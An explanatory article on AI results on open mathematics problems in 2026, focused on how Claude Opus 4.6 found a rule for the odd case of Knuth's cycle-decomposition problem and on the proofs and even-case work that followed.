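# Claude Opus 4.6's solution of Knuth's cycle problem and the other AI results on open mathematics problems in 2026

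## Open problems, proof checking and the results of 2026

In 2026 AI models began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An early case was a graph problem on which Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who writes *The Art of Computer Programming*, had spent several weeks. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), a note dated 28 February and revised on 6 March, reported that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 had found a general rule for the problem. By the end of November, models from Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had disproved a geometric conjecture from 1946, settled a question about fluids that carries a million-dollar prize, refuted standard assumptions about which computations must be slow, and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

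Knuth's cycle problem uses an m × m × m grid of points that wraps around, so a step off one face re-enters at the opposite face. Three one-way arcs leave each point, one along each axis. The task is to split all the arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed paths that visit every point exactly once, for every m greater than 2. For m = 3, this means dividing 81 arcs into three cycles of 27. The cases of odd and even m were solved separately, about a week apart.

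### What counts as open

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known published answer. Both halves of that definition cause trouble in practice.

An open problem first needs a precise statement. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected them on a website since 2023, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he had to work out the most sensible version of each unclear one. Even after this work, some statements have gaps. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in computer-readable form, reports that repeated attempts to state Erdős Problem 978 exactly showed that it needed several extra conditions to match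 the intended question.

Saying that a problem has "no known published answer" is reliable only if someone has searched the literature. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 333, believing it to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had already settled it. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's list, and Quanta Magazine reports that they found four new solutions and nine forgotten older ones. A list can also miss a newer solution. *Claude's Cycles*, the entry for Knuth's problem in Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* collection, lists the even case as open, although Knuth's revised note records a solution.

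The word "open" also doesn't measure difficulty. Knuth's problem was a few weeks old and grew out of the answer to a textbook exercise; Knuth and a friend, Filip Stappers, had worked on it. The unit distance problem, which dates from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. OpenAI (2026) quotes Noga Alon of Princeton as believing that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros encode how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians would call all three problems "open", so a count of open problems solved means little unless one knows which problems they were.

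### Four forms of answer

A **construction** is an explicit rule or object that shows that something exists. For example, to show that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them, let N be the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 101. None of the numbers from N + 2 to N + 101 is prime, because the first is divisible by 2, the next by 3, and so on up to the last, which is divisible by 101. Knuth's cycle problem is to find a construction.

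A **counterexample** is an object that shows a general statement to be false. For example, n = 40 is a counterexample to the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, because it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The formula does give a prime for every n from 0 to 39.

A proof of a general statement has to cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, every odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which has the same form, so the square of every odd number is odd. The Riemann hypothesis also needed a proof of this sort, but a longer one.

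An algorithm is a procedure for computing something, and finding one can settle an open problem about how many steps a computation needs. Andrey Kolmogorov once conjectured that no method could multiply two long numbers substantially faster than the one taught in school, where the work grows with the square of the number of digits. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster one. His method multiplies 10a + b by 10c + d by computing ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). Subtracting the first two products from the third gives ad + bc, the only other quantity needed, so the method uses three multiplications instead of four. When this step is applied repeatedly, the saving grows without limit as the numbers get longer.

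A result can take more than one of these forms. Karatsuba's algorithm was also a counterexample to Kolmogorov's conjecture, and the 2026 counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is an infinite family of constructions. Some results don't fully answer a question but prove a bound, which is a limit that some quantity cannot cross. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, contains a construction of a type of group whose existence had been in doubt, a disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups, and new bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space.

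### Testing many cases and proving all of them

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, so a long run of successes does not prove a general rule. The same caution applies to Knuth's problem, where a computer can check any single value of m by following the arcs and seeing whether each loop visits every point. Before Claude's attempt, Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Knuth judged it highly likely from these that solutions always exist, but they gave no rule for m = 17. Claude's rule was a short program that works from m alone. Stappers ran it for all 50 odd values from 3 to 101 without a failure, but Knuth still wanted a proof.

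Knuth's own counts show why. There are 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles in the grid for m = 3, and Knuth defined a fixed recipe for stretching any of them to larger odd m. The recipe works at m = 5 for 1,012 of them. At m = 7 it still works for 996. Sixteen rules, in other words, pass the first test and fail the next one. (The 996 survivors turn out to work for every odd m, but it takes an argument to know that.)

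Such an argument replaces the specific number with the letter m. In one part of Knuth's proof, a coordinate moves around a circle of m positions in steps of 2. These steps eventually reach every position if m is odd, but only half of them if m is even. The same reasoning covers m = 5 and m = 5,000,001, and it suggests why the even case needed a different rule.

### Lean, Mathlib and formalization

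AI models produce a lot of wrong proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind sweep of the Erdős problems in which reviewers graded 200 candidate solutions and found 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI had written and checked and that no human had read or would read.

The usual remedy is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. To prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd, the writer first defines "odd" (n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some integer k) and states the claim. Lean then shows what remains to be proved, and the writer supplies steps until nothing remains. The word "sorry" can stand in for a missing piece, but a proof that still contains it does not count. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief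 architect, stresses that only a small core program, the kernel, needs to be trusted, and that other programs can independently recheck an exported proof.

Formalization means rewriting a statement or a proof in a language such as Lean. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, so basic concepts such as prime numbers don't have to be defined again for each proof. Mathlib also includes a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved.

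People were formalizing proofs well before 2026. According to the Lean project's site (Lean, 2026), the Fields medallist Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections and without fully understanding the proof. The scale grew in 2026. The AI system described in *LeanMarathon* needed 8,513 lines of Lean to formalize a paper on a single Erdős problem. Anthropic says its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude agents wrote in August, runs to 13 million lines. The theorem had already been proved in the 1990s, so this did not solve an open problem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community project to formalize the same proof by hand, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude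 did it*.

Formalizing a proof sometimes corrects it. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the startup Harmonic, formalized it in Lean. The human authors noticed only afterwards that a step in ChatGPT's draft was false, which was confusing because the Lean proof was already complete. They translated the Lean back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

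A successful Lean check establishes that the proof proves the statement as written in Lean, but that statement may not be the one mathematicians care about. Such errors are common, and contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that failed to capture the intended problem. The checker itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem because of a flaw in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, which the developers have since patched. Partly because of such bugs, people now run more than one checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used several independently written checkers as well as Lean's own kernel. I don't think the bug is a serious argument against Lean proofs in general.

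Checking a proof does not make it readable. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks on that proof do not explain it. The proof is some 17 million lines long and has no readable paper.

### Agents and internal models

A chatbot answers one message at a time, while an agent is a model that runs programs and takes many steps by itself. On Knuth's problem, Claude repeatedly wrote a test program, ran it and recorded what it had learned. It found the successful rule on the thirty-first such exploration, after about an hour. A subagent is an agent that another agent directs. Anthropic describes a run in August in which one Claude model coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group of agents that solved the problem of whether the equations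 of fluid motion can break down had about 10,000 working at once.

Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three weeks when it solved the odd case, so anybody could try the same prompt. Most of the year's larger results, including the several hundred on open problems that OpenAI published on 6 October, came from internal models, which a company uses but has not released to the public. Outsiders can check those proofs but cannot rerun the process, and they depend on the company to disclose how much humans contributed, how many attempts were made and what the work cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on attempts, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports about 4,000 problems posed and 372 groups of results.

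### From the end of 2025 to November 2026

At the end of 2025, AI was a useful assistant on open problems but had little record of solving them alone. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that uses problems with known answers. Research results were more modest. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36. In October, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method from 1983 always converges, a question open for 42 years, but he had to catch the model's errors and feed the correct parts back in. Terence Tao, also of UCLA, spoke of "scattered successes among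 a big sea of unreported failures". According to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own was solved in the first week of January 2026.

The table gives the main results from then on, dated by the primary documents where these carry a date.

| Date in 2026 | Company and model | Problem | Form of the answer |
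|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro, with Harmonic's Aristotle | Erdős Problem 728, on divisibility of factorials | Proof of a general statement, in Lean |
| 28 February | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Knuth's cycle problem, odd case | Construction |
| March | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | Knuth's cycle problem, even case | Construction, with a proof |
| May | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro, with human co-authors | Erdős Problem 1196, on sets in which no number divides another | Proof of a general statement |
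| 20 May | OpenAI, internal model | Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample |
| 1 August | OpenAI, internal version of Astra | Ten problems, from sphere packing to group theory | Constructions, disproofs and bounds |
| August | Anthropic, internal Claude model | Share of zeta zeros proved to lie on the line | Bound, raised from 41.6% to 67.2% |
| 8 September | OpenAI, internal model | Navier–Stokes problem | Counterexample: a smooth flow that breaks down |
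| 6 October | OpenAI, internal model | October release: 372 groups of results | Mixed |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic, internal models | Standard hardness assumptions in computer science | Algorithms |
| 20 November | Anthropic, Claude, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | Riemann hypothesis | Proof of a general statement, only in Lean |

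## How Claude found a solution to Knuth's problem for odd m

### The exact problem

In Knuth's cycle problem, each of the m³ vertices has a label ijk, where the coordinates i, j and k are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. Each vertex has three outgoing arcs, one for each coordinate, which raise that coordinate by 1 or return it to 0 if it was m − 1. Knuth calls this "bumping" the coordinate. With m = 3, for example, bumping i, j or k at 201 leads to 001, 211 or 202 respectively.

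The task is to find a rule that divides all 3m³ arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles of length m³ for every m greater than 2.

The obvious rule, which always bumps i in the first cycle, j in the second and k in the third, uses every arc once, but its loops close too early. Starting at 000 and bumping only i leads back to 000 after m steps, so for m = 3 the first "cycle" is really nine separate loops of three vertices. A working rule has to switch directions at the right places so that each cycle visits all m³ vertices before it closes.

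### Where it came from and how old it is

Knuth ran into the problem while drafting the part of *The Art of Computer Programming* on Hamiltonian cycles. In a December draft of that part, *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles* (Knuth, 2025), he asks readers whether its research problems are still open and mentions that the answers to the exercises contain more unsolved questions. The cycle problem also began in the answer to an exercise, where Knuth, who had solved m = 3, asked for a generalization. Filip Stappers, whom he thanks in the draft for detailed comments, then found solutions for m = 4 to 16 by computer.

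The question starts at m = 3 because the smaller case, m = 2, has no solution. Knuth credits the proof to a 1982 article by Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (Park, 2026) explains that the grid for m = 2 has only twelve Hamiltonian cycles, and at least two of any three share an arc.

Knuth wrote that he had been working on the problem for several weeks. *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a lecture that Knuth gave at Stanford in December, also places the start of the story in February 2026. Accounts that call the problem decades old are wrong, as are the slides *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026), which describe it as "open for years".

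The confusion may come from related questions, some of which are old. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (Park, 2026) reviews them. William Trotter and Paul Erdős determined when a two-dimensional grid of this kind, possibly with unequal sides, has a Hamiltonian cycle. Stephen Curran and David Witte showed that grids in three or more dimensions always have one, and Kevin Keating determined when a two-dimensional grid splits completely into two Hamiltonian cycles. Splitting a three-dimensional grid completely into such cycles was a natural next case, but Knuth's question about it was new.

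### Why trying everything fails

At each vertex, the three outgoing arcs have to go to three different cycles, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to hand them out. For m = 3 there are 27 vertices and therefore 6²⁷ possible assignments, about 10²¹. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need some 32,000 years. For m = 4 the number is 6⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁴⁹. (The slides mentioned above give the number as 3 to the power m³, but that counts only the choices for a single cycle.)

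Solutions are also rare. Knuth counted exactly 4,554 ways to split the arcs for m = 3. Each corresponds to six assignments, because the three cycles can swap names, so about one assignment in 4 × 10¹⁶ works. Checking an assignment also requires following its cycles, because a cycle can look fine at every vertex and still close too early.

Good search programs avoid most of this work by discarding bad partial assignments early. The results for m up to 16 show that a computer can handle grids of 4,096 vertices. But to get a rule for every m, somebody has to find a pattern in the results or think of one without them.

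### What Stappers put in

Stappers put the question to Claude in Knuth's exact wording. That wording defines the graph in two lines and asks for a general decomposition. It doesn't mention any difference between odd and even m, and it doesn't include the solutions that Stappers already had. (A reader's commentary, *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, lists those solutions among the things that Claude received, but Knuth doesn't report this.)

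He also required Claude to update a file called plan.md after every test program it ran, before doing anything else. He wrote in his instructions, "Do not start the next exploration until the previous one is documented here." An exploration is therefore roughly one round of work with its entry in the file.

The 31-step session did not always run smoothly. Random errors sometimes stopped Claude, and Stappers had to restart it, losing some of the earlier search results. Claude also repeatedly failed to follow the rule about plan.md, so he had to remind it after every two or three programs.

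Knuth doesn't mention Stappers giving Claude any mathematical hints during the work on odd m. The reminders probably still mattered, because the last step depended on a result from ten explorations earlier. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* concludes that this was not autonomous research and that Claude "needs hand-holding". That is fair, although a short script could have sent most of the reminders.

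### Explorations 1 to 14: patterns for the whole grid

Claude began by restating the problem as choosing a permutation of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 at every vertex, which assigns the vertex's three outgoing arcs to the three cycles. Because each choice is a permutation, no two cycles leave a vertex by the same arc. The permutations must also make each cycle a single loop through the whole grid.

Claude first tried a simple family of rules that assign each vertex a number g, which is 0, 1 or 2. The first cycle takes direction g, the second cycle the next direction and the third cycle the one after that, so there is only one function to find. Claude tested linear formulas, in which g is the remainder of ai + bj + ck on division by 3 for constants a, b and c, and then some quadratic ones, but none of them worked.

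The second exploration, for m = 3, was a depth-first search, which follows one line of choices as far as it will go and then backs up. Claude noted that with 6²⁷ possibilities, the search was too slow without better ways to discard bad branches.

For the third, Claude worked on the two-dimensional version of the problem. Its path, which it called a serpentine pattern, bumps the first coordinate m − 1 times, bumps the second once, and repeats this m times. For m = 3 the path is 00, 10, 20, 21, 01, 11, 12, 22, 02 and back to 00, which covers all nine points. The unused arcs form a second Hamiltonian cycle, which solves the two-dimensional problem. Knuth found this step "really impressive", partly because Claude had written the pattern for general m while supposedly looking only at m = 3.

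The same path can also be described using the sum of the two coordinates, which matters later. The second coordinate goes up when the sum is m − 1 (or m − 1 plus a multiple of m), and otherwise the first one does, so the direction of each step depends only on which diagonal the point is on.

In exploration 4, Claude built the three-dimensional serpentine, which Knuth recognized as a classical sequence, the modular m-ary Gray code, where each step changes a single digit by 1. It gives one Hamiltonian cycle, but the two remaining arcs at each vertex must form two more. Claude described these remaining arcs as having a "rigid structure". In exploration 5 it found some cycles among them, but they didn't lead to a solution. Claude then tried several other approaches, including a closer look at the vertices where i + j + k leaves remainder m − 1 when divided by m, but found nothing promising until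 exploration 15.

### Explorations 15 to 25: layers and simulated annealing

At exploration 15, Claude sorted the vertices into layers, which it called "fibers", by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arc raises that sum by 1, so arcs from each layer lead to the next, and arcs from layer m − 1 lead back to layer 0. Within a layer, i and j determine k, so the pair (i, j) is enough to identify a vertex. Each step raises i, raises j or leaves both unchanged.

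Park uses the same layers in his own proof and explains why they help. A path visits layer 0 exactly once in every m steps, so it covers all m³ vertices if and only if its returns to layer 0 cover all m² vertices there. For m = 9, this means following 81 vertices instead of 729.

In this setting, Claude first tried a rule in which the choice of permutation depended only on the layer. No such rule can work, because one trip through all the layers would shift every vertex of layer 0 by the same amount. After m trips, the total shift in each coordinate would be a multiple of m, so the path would return to its start within m² steps instead of the required m³. The choice must also depend on the position within the layer, at least in some layers.

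Claude then wrote the layer description into a program. In exploration 18, an exhaustive search for m = 3 found a valid solution in 0.1 seconds after examining 10,932 partial assignments. Claude had given up on the same case in exploration 2 because it was too slow. The solution used the same permutation at every vertex of layer 0.

Exploration 20 used simulated annealing, a search that starts from a random assignment and changes it a little at a time. The search sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck at the first near-solution, but it does so less often as it goes on. For m = 4, it found a solution with a similarly uniform layer.

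Exploration 21 combined two earlier ideas by using one fixed permutation in layer 0 and a version of the two-dimensional serpentine in all the other layers. This looked promising if and only if m was odd, which is the first sign in Knuth's account that odd and even m behave differently.

Claude then ran simulated annealing on a larger scale. By exploration 24 it had reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8, but it saw no way to generalize them. After exploration 25 it concluded that annealing "can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

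### Explorations 26 to 31: a near miss and a return

For a while Claude stopped working with layers and tried to think directly about what makes a cycle Hamiltonian. This almost worked at exploration 27, when Claude took the three-dimensional serpentine as the first cycle and made the other two from it by rotating the roles of i, j and k. All three cycles were Hamiltonian for every m it tested, from 3 to 9.

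The three cycles overlapped at 3(m − 1) vertices, all in layer m − 1, where they didn't take three different arcs. That is 6 of the 27 vertices for m = 3, but only 24 of 729 for m = 9. Claude couldn't repair these overlaps. At exploration 29, it proved that many plausible repairs were impossible and abandoned the approach of rotating one cycle and patching a single layer. The rule would have to treat i, j and k differently.

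Exploration 30 went back to a solution that annealing had found at exploration 20. Claude noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In layer 0 it depended on j, and in layers 1 and 2 it depended on i. (A grid with m = 3 has exactly these three layers, so this was presumably a solution for m = 3, although Knuth's summary of exploration 20 mentions only m = 4.)

In exploration 31, about an hour into the session, Claude turned this observation into a Python program that takes any m. The program produced three valid cycles for each of m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

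### The rule and a worked example

The rule first computes the layer s of the current vertex. In layer 0, it checks whether j equals m − 1. In the last layer, m − 1, it checks whether i equals 0, and in the layers between, it checks whether i equals m − 1. The result determines which coordinate each cycle bumps next.

| Layer s | Condition | First cycle bumps | Second cycle bumps | Third cycle bumps |
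|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| 1 to m − 2 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 1 to m − 2 | any other i | j | i | k |
| m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |

Each row contains i, j and k once, so the three cycles leave every vertex by three different arcs. Knuth had to prove separately that each cycle is a single loop, because the table doesn't show this.

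For m = 3, layer 1 is the only layer between the first and the last. The first cycle, starting from 000, goes as follows.

| Step | Vertex | Layer s | Condition that applies | Bump | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 0 | j is not 2 | k | 001 |
| 2 | 001 | 1 | i is not 2 | j | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 2 | i is 0 | k | 012 |
| 4 | 012 | 0 | j is not 2 | k | 010 |
| 5 | 010 | 1 | i is not 2 | j | 020 |
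| 6 | 020 | 2 | i is 0 | k | 021 |
| 7 | 021 | 0 | j is 2 | i | 121 |
| 8 | 121 | 1 | i is not 2 | j | 101 |
| 9 | 101 | 2 | i is not 0 | j | 111 |

At step 4, the coordinates of 012 add up to 3, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, and bumping k takes it from 2 back to 0. The first seven vertices all have i = 0. The other two, 022 and 002, come at the end, and step 27 leads from 002 back to 000.

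These steps match the C program that Knuth wrote by simplifying Claude's Python code. In the program, each row of the rule is a string of three digits, with 0 for i, 1 for j and 2 for k. The first digit gives the coordinate to bump in the first cycle. At 000 the string is 210, so the program bumps k. At 021 the string is 012, so it bumps i. The nine steps also match the full cycle of 27 vertices that Knuth printed in his note.

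The rule requires m to be odd. For m = 4, the first cycle runs from 000 through 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003, then returns to 000 after 8 steps, missing 56 of the 64 vertices.

Stappers successfully tested the Python program up to m = 101, where each of the three cycles has to pass through 1,030,301 vertices without a repeat. He then sent the news to Knuth.

### How much was search and how much was reasoning

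Claude and Stappers each found solutions for particular values of m by search alone, but no rule that covered the rest. Claude's purely structural ideas didn't solve the problem either. The serpentine gave an elegant first cycle, but neither the leftover arcs nor the rotated copies gave the other two.

Claude found the rule by reading a solution that annealing had produced in exploration 20. Its verdict after exploration 25 was therefore only half right. Annealing couldn't produce a general construction, but Claude could derive one from the earlier output once it looked at that output in the right way.

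The layers made this possible, and they are the best evidence of reasoning in the session. They didn't come from a search program. They turned a hopeless search for m = 3 into one that took a tenth of a second, and they made the solution readable, because its dependence on a single coordinate shows up only after the vertices are sorted by layer. Park used the same idea, which suggests that it is natural for a specialist and need not count as a great leap. But it wasn't in Stappers's question, and Claude took fourteen explorations to find it.

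The last step, from one solution to a rule for all odd m, was easier than it looks. The hard part was thinking of the right kind of rule. The rule Claude found depends only on whether a number is 0, m − 1 or something in between. For m = 3, these possibilities are 0, 2 and 1, so any solution for m = 3 can be extended to a candidate rule for larger m. Knuth found that 760 of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3 give a correct rule for every odd m when extended this way. Someone who already had this kind of rule in mind could have picked solutions for m = 3 at random, tested each on m = 5 and m = 7, and expected to succeed after about six tries.

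Knuth's account relies largely on Claude's own notes on what it had tried. It covers a single session, so it doesn't show how often the same prompt would succeed. When Stappers asked Claude to continue with even m, it got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its test programs correctly, so he stopped it. Claude's program for odd m had passed its tests, but Claude had offered no argument for why it should work for every odd m.

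## Proofs, the even case and higher dimensions

Claude's program for odd m had passed every test up to m = 101, but nobody had proved that it works for larger odd m. Knuth wrote the proof himself, and the 2 March version of his note gives it for all three cycles.

### Following the first cycle through layer 0

The first cycle is Hamiltonian if it visits all m² vertices in layer 0, where i + j + k is divisible by m. Knuth therefore only has to follow the cycle's visits to this layer.

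Under Claude's rule, this cycle bumps i only in layer 0, when j = m − 1. It therefore stays at each value of i for a long stretch, and Knuth can treat these stretches one at a time.

Take i = 0, and suppose the cycle is in layer 0 at a vertex where j is not m − 1. It bumps k once. It then bumps j in each of the m − 2 layers from 1 to m − 2, and in layer m − 1 it bumps k again because i = 0. When it gets back to layer 0, k has gone up by 2. (Meanwhile j has gone up by m − 2, which on a circle of m positions is the same as going down by 2.)

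The first visit to layer 0 in this stretch has k = 3, and k increases by 2 modulo m with each later visit. The cycle leaves the stretch when j = m − 1, which in layer 0 with i = 0 means k = 1. For m = 5, k takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, so all five values occur before the cycle leaves the stretch.

The same thing happens for every odd m. Steps of 2 around a circle of m positions land on every other position on the first lap and on the skipped ones on the second, so they return to the start only after m steps. The value 1 comes last because the next step leads back to 3. If m is even, the steps return to the start after one lap and reach only odd values of k. The cycle then moves on to i = 1 with half of the vertices at i = 0 unvisited, and those vertices form a separate loop of m²/2 steps. For m = 4, this is the 8-step loop through 000 that makes Claude's rule fail.

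The other values of i cause no trouble, because j changes by only 1 between visits to layer 0.

| Value of i | Change in j between visits to layer 0 | Values of j for m = 5, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | down by 2 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1 to m − 2 | down by 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 |
| m − 1 | up by 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Each stretch ends with j = m − 1, where the cycle bumps i. After the stretch with i = m − 1, the cycle is back where it entered i = 0. It has made m visits to layer 0 for each of the m values of i, or m² in all, so it is Hamiltonian.

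Knuth proves the other two cycles in an appendix, and both also depend on steps of 2. In the second cycle, i goes down by 2 between visits to layer 0. In the third, i goes up by 2 whenever j is not m − 1.

Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, formalized this proof and posted the result on 4 March, five days after Knuth first heard of Claude's program. Knuth was glad to have it checked "because I've been getting more errorprone lately".

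### 760 rules of the same kind

Claude's rule depends only on whether each of i, j and the layer s is 0, m − 1 or something in between. Knuth calls any rule with this property "Claude-like" and counted how many of them work. He reduced this question about infinitely many grids to the grid with m = 3.

He starts from the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3. To stretch one of them to a larger grid, he replaces each of i, j and s by 0 if it is 0, by 2 if it is m − 1 and by 1 otherwise. The new values give a vertex of the small grid, and the stretched cycle bumps the same coordinate that the small cycle bumps there. For example, at vertex 301 with m = 5, i = 3 becomes 1, j = 0 stays 0 and s = 4 becomes 2, which gives the vertex 101 of the small grid. Claude's first cycle goes from 101 to 111, so the stretched cycle bumps j and goes from 301 to 311.

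Most cycles don't survive this. The one that comes first in dictionary order closes after 75 steps at m = 5, when it should take 125. Knuth calls a cycle generalizable if its stretched version is Hamiltonian for every odd m, and 996 of the 11,502 are. (His March note states this without printing the arguments for all 996.)

Finding three Hamiltonian cycles that share no arcs is an exact cover problem, for which standard programs exist. Knuth found the 4,554 solutions for m = 3 this way, and 760 of them use only generalizable cycles.

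Those 760 are exactly the Claude-like rules that work for every odd m. At each vertex of a larger grid, the three stretched cycles move as the small cycles do at a single vertex of the small grid, where they use three different arcs. The stretched cycles therefore never share an arc, so the rule works if and only if each of them is Hamiltonian.

Of the 4,554 solutions, 760 use only generalizable cycles. That share, about one in six, is surprisingly high because only about 9% of the Hamiltonian cycles are generalizable. If the three cycles in a solution were each generalizable independently at that rate, we would expect only about three such solutions.

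Knuth looked through several of the 760 for a nicer rule than Claude's and didn't find one. A correspondent who uses the name Exocija then sent him a simpler one, which was already number 369 on Knuth's list.

| Layer s | Condition | First cycle bumps | Second cycle bumps | Third cycle bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | j = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 0 | any other j | i | k | j |
| 1 to m − 2 | none | i | j | k |
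| m − 1 | j = 0 | j | i | k |
| m − 1 | any other j | j | k | i |

This rule does not depend on i, and each cycle follows its own axis in all but two layers. Exocija told Knuth that the proof came from pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The proof in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* also follows the visits to layer 0. In the first cycle, j goes up by 1 between visits while i + j stays the same, until j wraps around to 0 and i + j drops by 1. This works like a car's mileage counter, where one dial moves one place each time the dial before it completes a turn, so the cycle runs through all m² combinations for any m. The third cycle works the same way, with i − j in place of i + j. Only the second cycle requires m to be odd, because there j goes down by 2 between visits, and by the time it has taken every value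 once, i has gone up by 2.

### Why even m is harder

These rules fail for even m because of the steps of 2, but that doesn't rule out a small repair. In his March paper on the three-dimensional grid, Park showed that a class of repairs can't work.

Under the obvious rule, each cycle keeps to its own axis and falls into m² loops. One way to improve the rule is to have two of the cycles trade outgoing arcs at some set of vertices, so that each still enters every vertex once. Graph theorists call this a Kempe swap. Park proves that a Kempe swap doesn't change the product of the three cycles' signs. A cycle's sign depends on whether an even or odd number of pairwise exchanges would produce it.

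A Kempe swap therefore changes the total number of loops by an even number. A solution has three loops, one for each cycle. If m is odd, the starting number 3m² is odd, so parity doesn't prevent the swaps from reaching 3. If m is even, 3m² is even, so the total stays even and can never be 3.

Claude's rule for odd m differs from the obvious rule only by swaps of this kind. For m = 4, its three cycles split into 2, 3 and 5 loops, 10 in total, and no further swaps between two cycles could turn them into a solution. Stappers's computer results had already shown that solutions for even m exist, but a rule for them has to rearrange arcs among all three cycles at once.

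### One week in March

Stappers had stopped Claude's first attempt at even m when it got stuck, but he tried again on 2 March for about four hours. Knuth quotes his report that Claude "made some progress, but not a full solution". Claude's last program set up part of a layered construction, similar to the one for odd m, and then searched for the rest. Stappers suggested using a constraint solver from OR-Tools, Google's open-source toolkit, and solutions then appeared within seconds. But each new m still needed its own search, and he noticed that Claude spent the last part of the session making the search faster when it should have been looking for a general rule.

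On 4 March Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had produced a rule for every even m from 8 up. He had tested it for all even m up to 200 and for some random values between 400 and 2,000. The grid has 8 billion vertices at m = 2,000. Ho thought a proof by hand would be much harder than for odd m because the pattern was "way more complex".

He then asked GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released, for a rigorous proof that the program always yields three cycles of length m³, some insight into why it works, and simpler constructions if there were any. He included a link to Knuth's note in the prompt. The model returned a 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), dated 6 March. Ho told Knuth that he hadn't edited it, and Knuth called it "apparently flawless".

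The rule is less chaotic than it looked, because every layer except the last two follows the obvious pattern. In layer m − 1, the choice depends only on whether i is one of the two middle values, m/2 − 1 and m/2. Only layer m − 2 is complicated, and it needs a long table of cases.

As in the odd case, the proof follows the visits to layer 0, which it treats as m rows of m points. Under the obvious rule, each row would be a separate loop. The two special layers cut these loops open and join them. In the second cycle, for example, each point on a chosen starting row leads to its neighbour, except the last. From the last point, the path visits every point of the other rows and then returns to the first point of the starting row, making a single cycle of m² visits.

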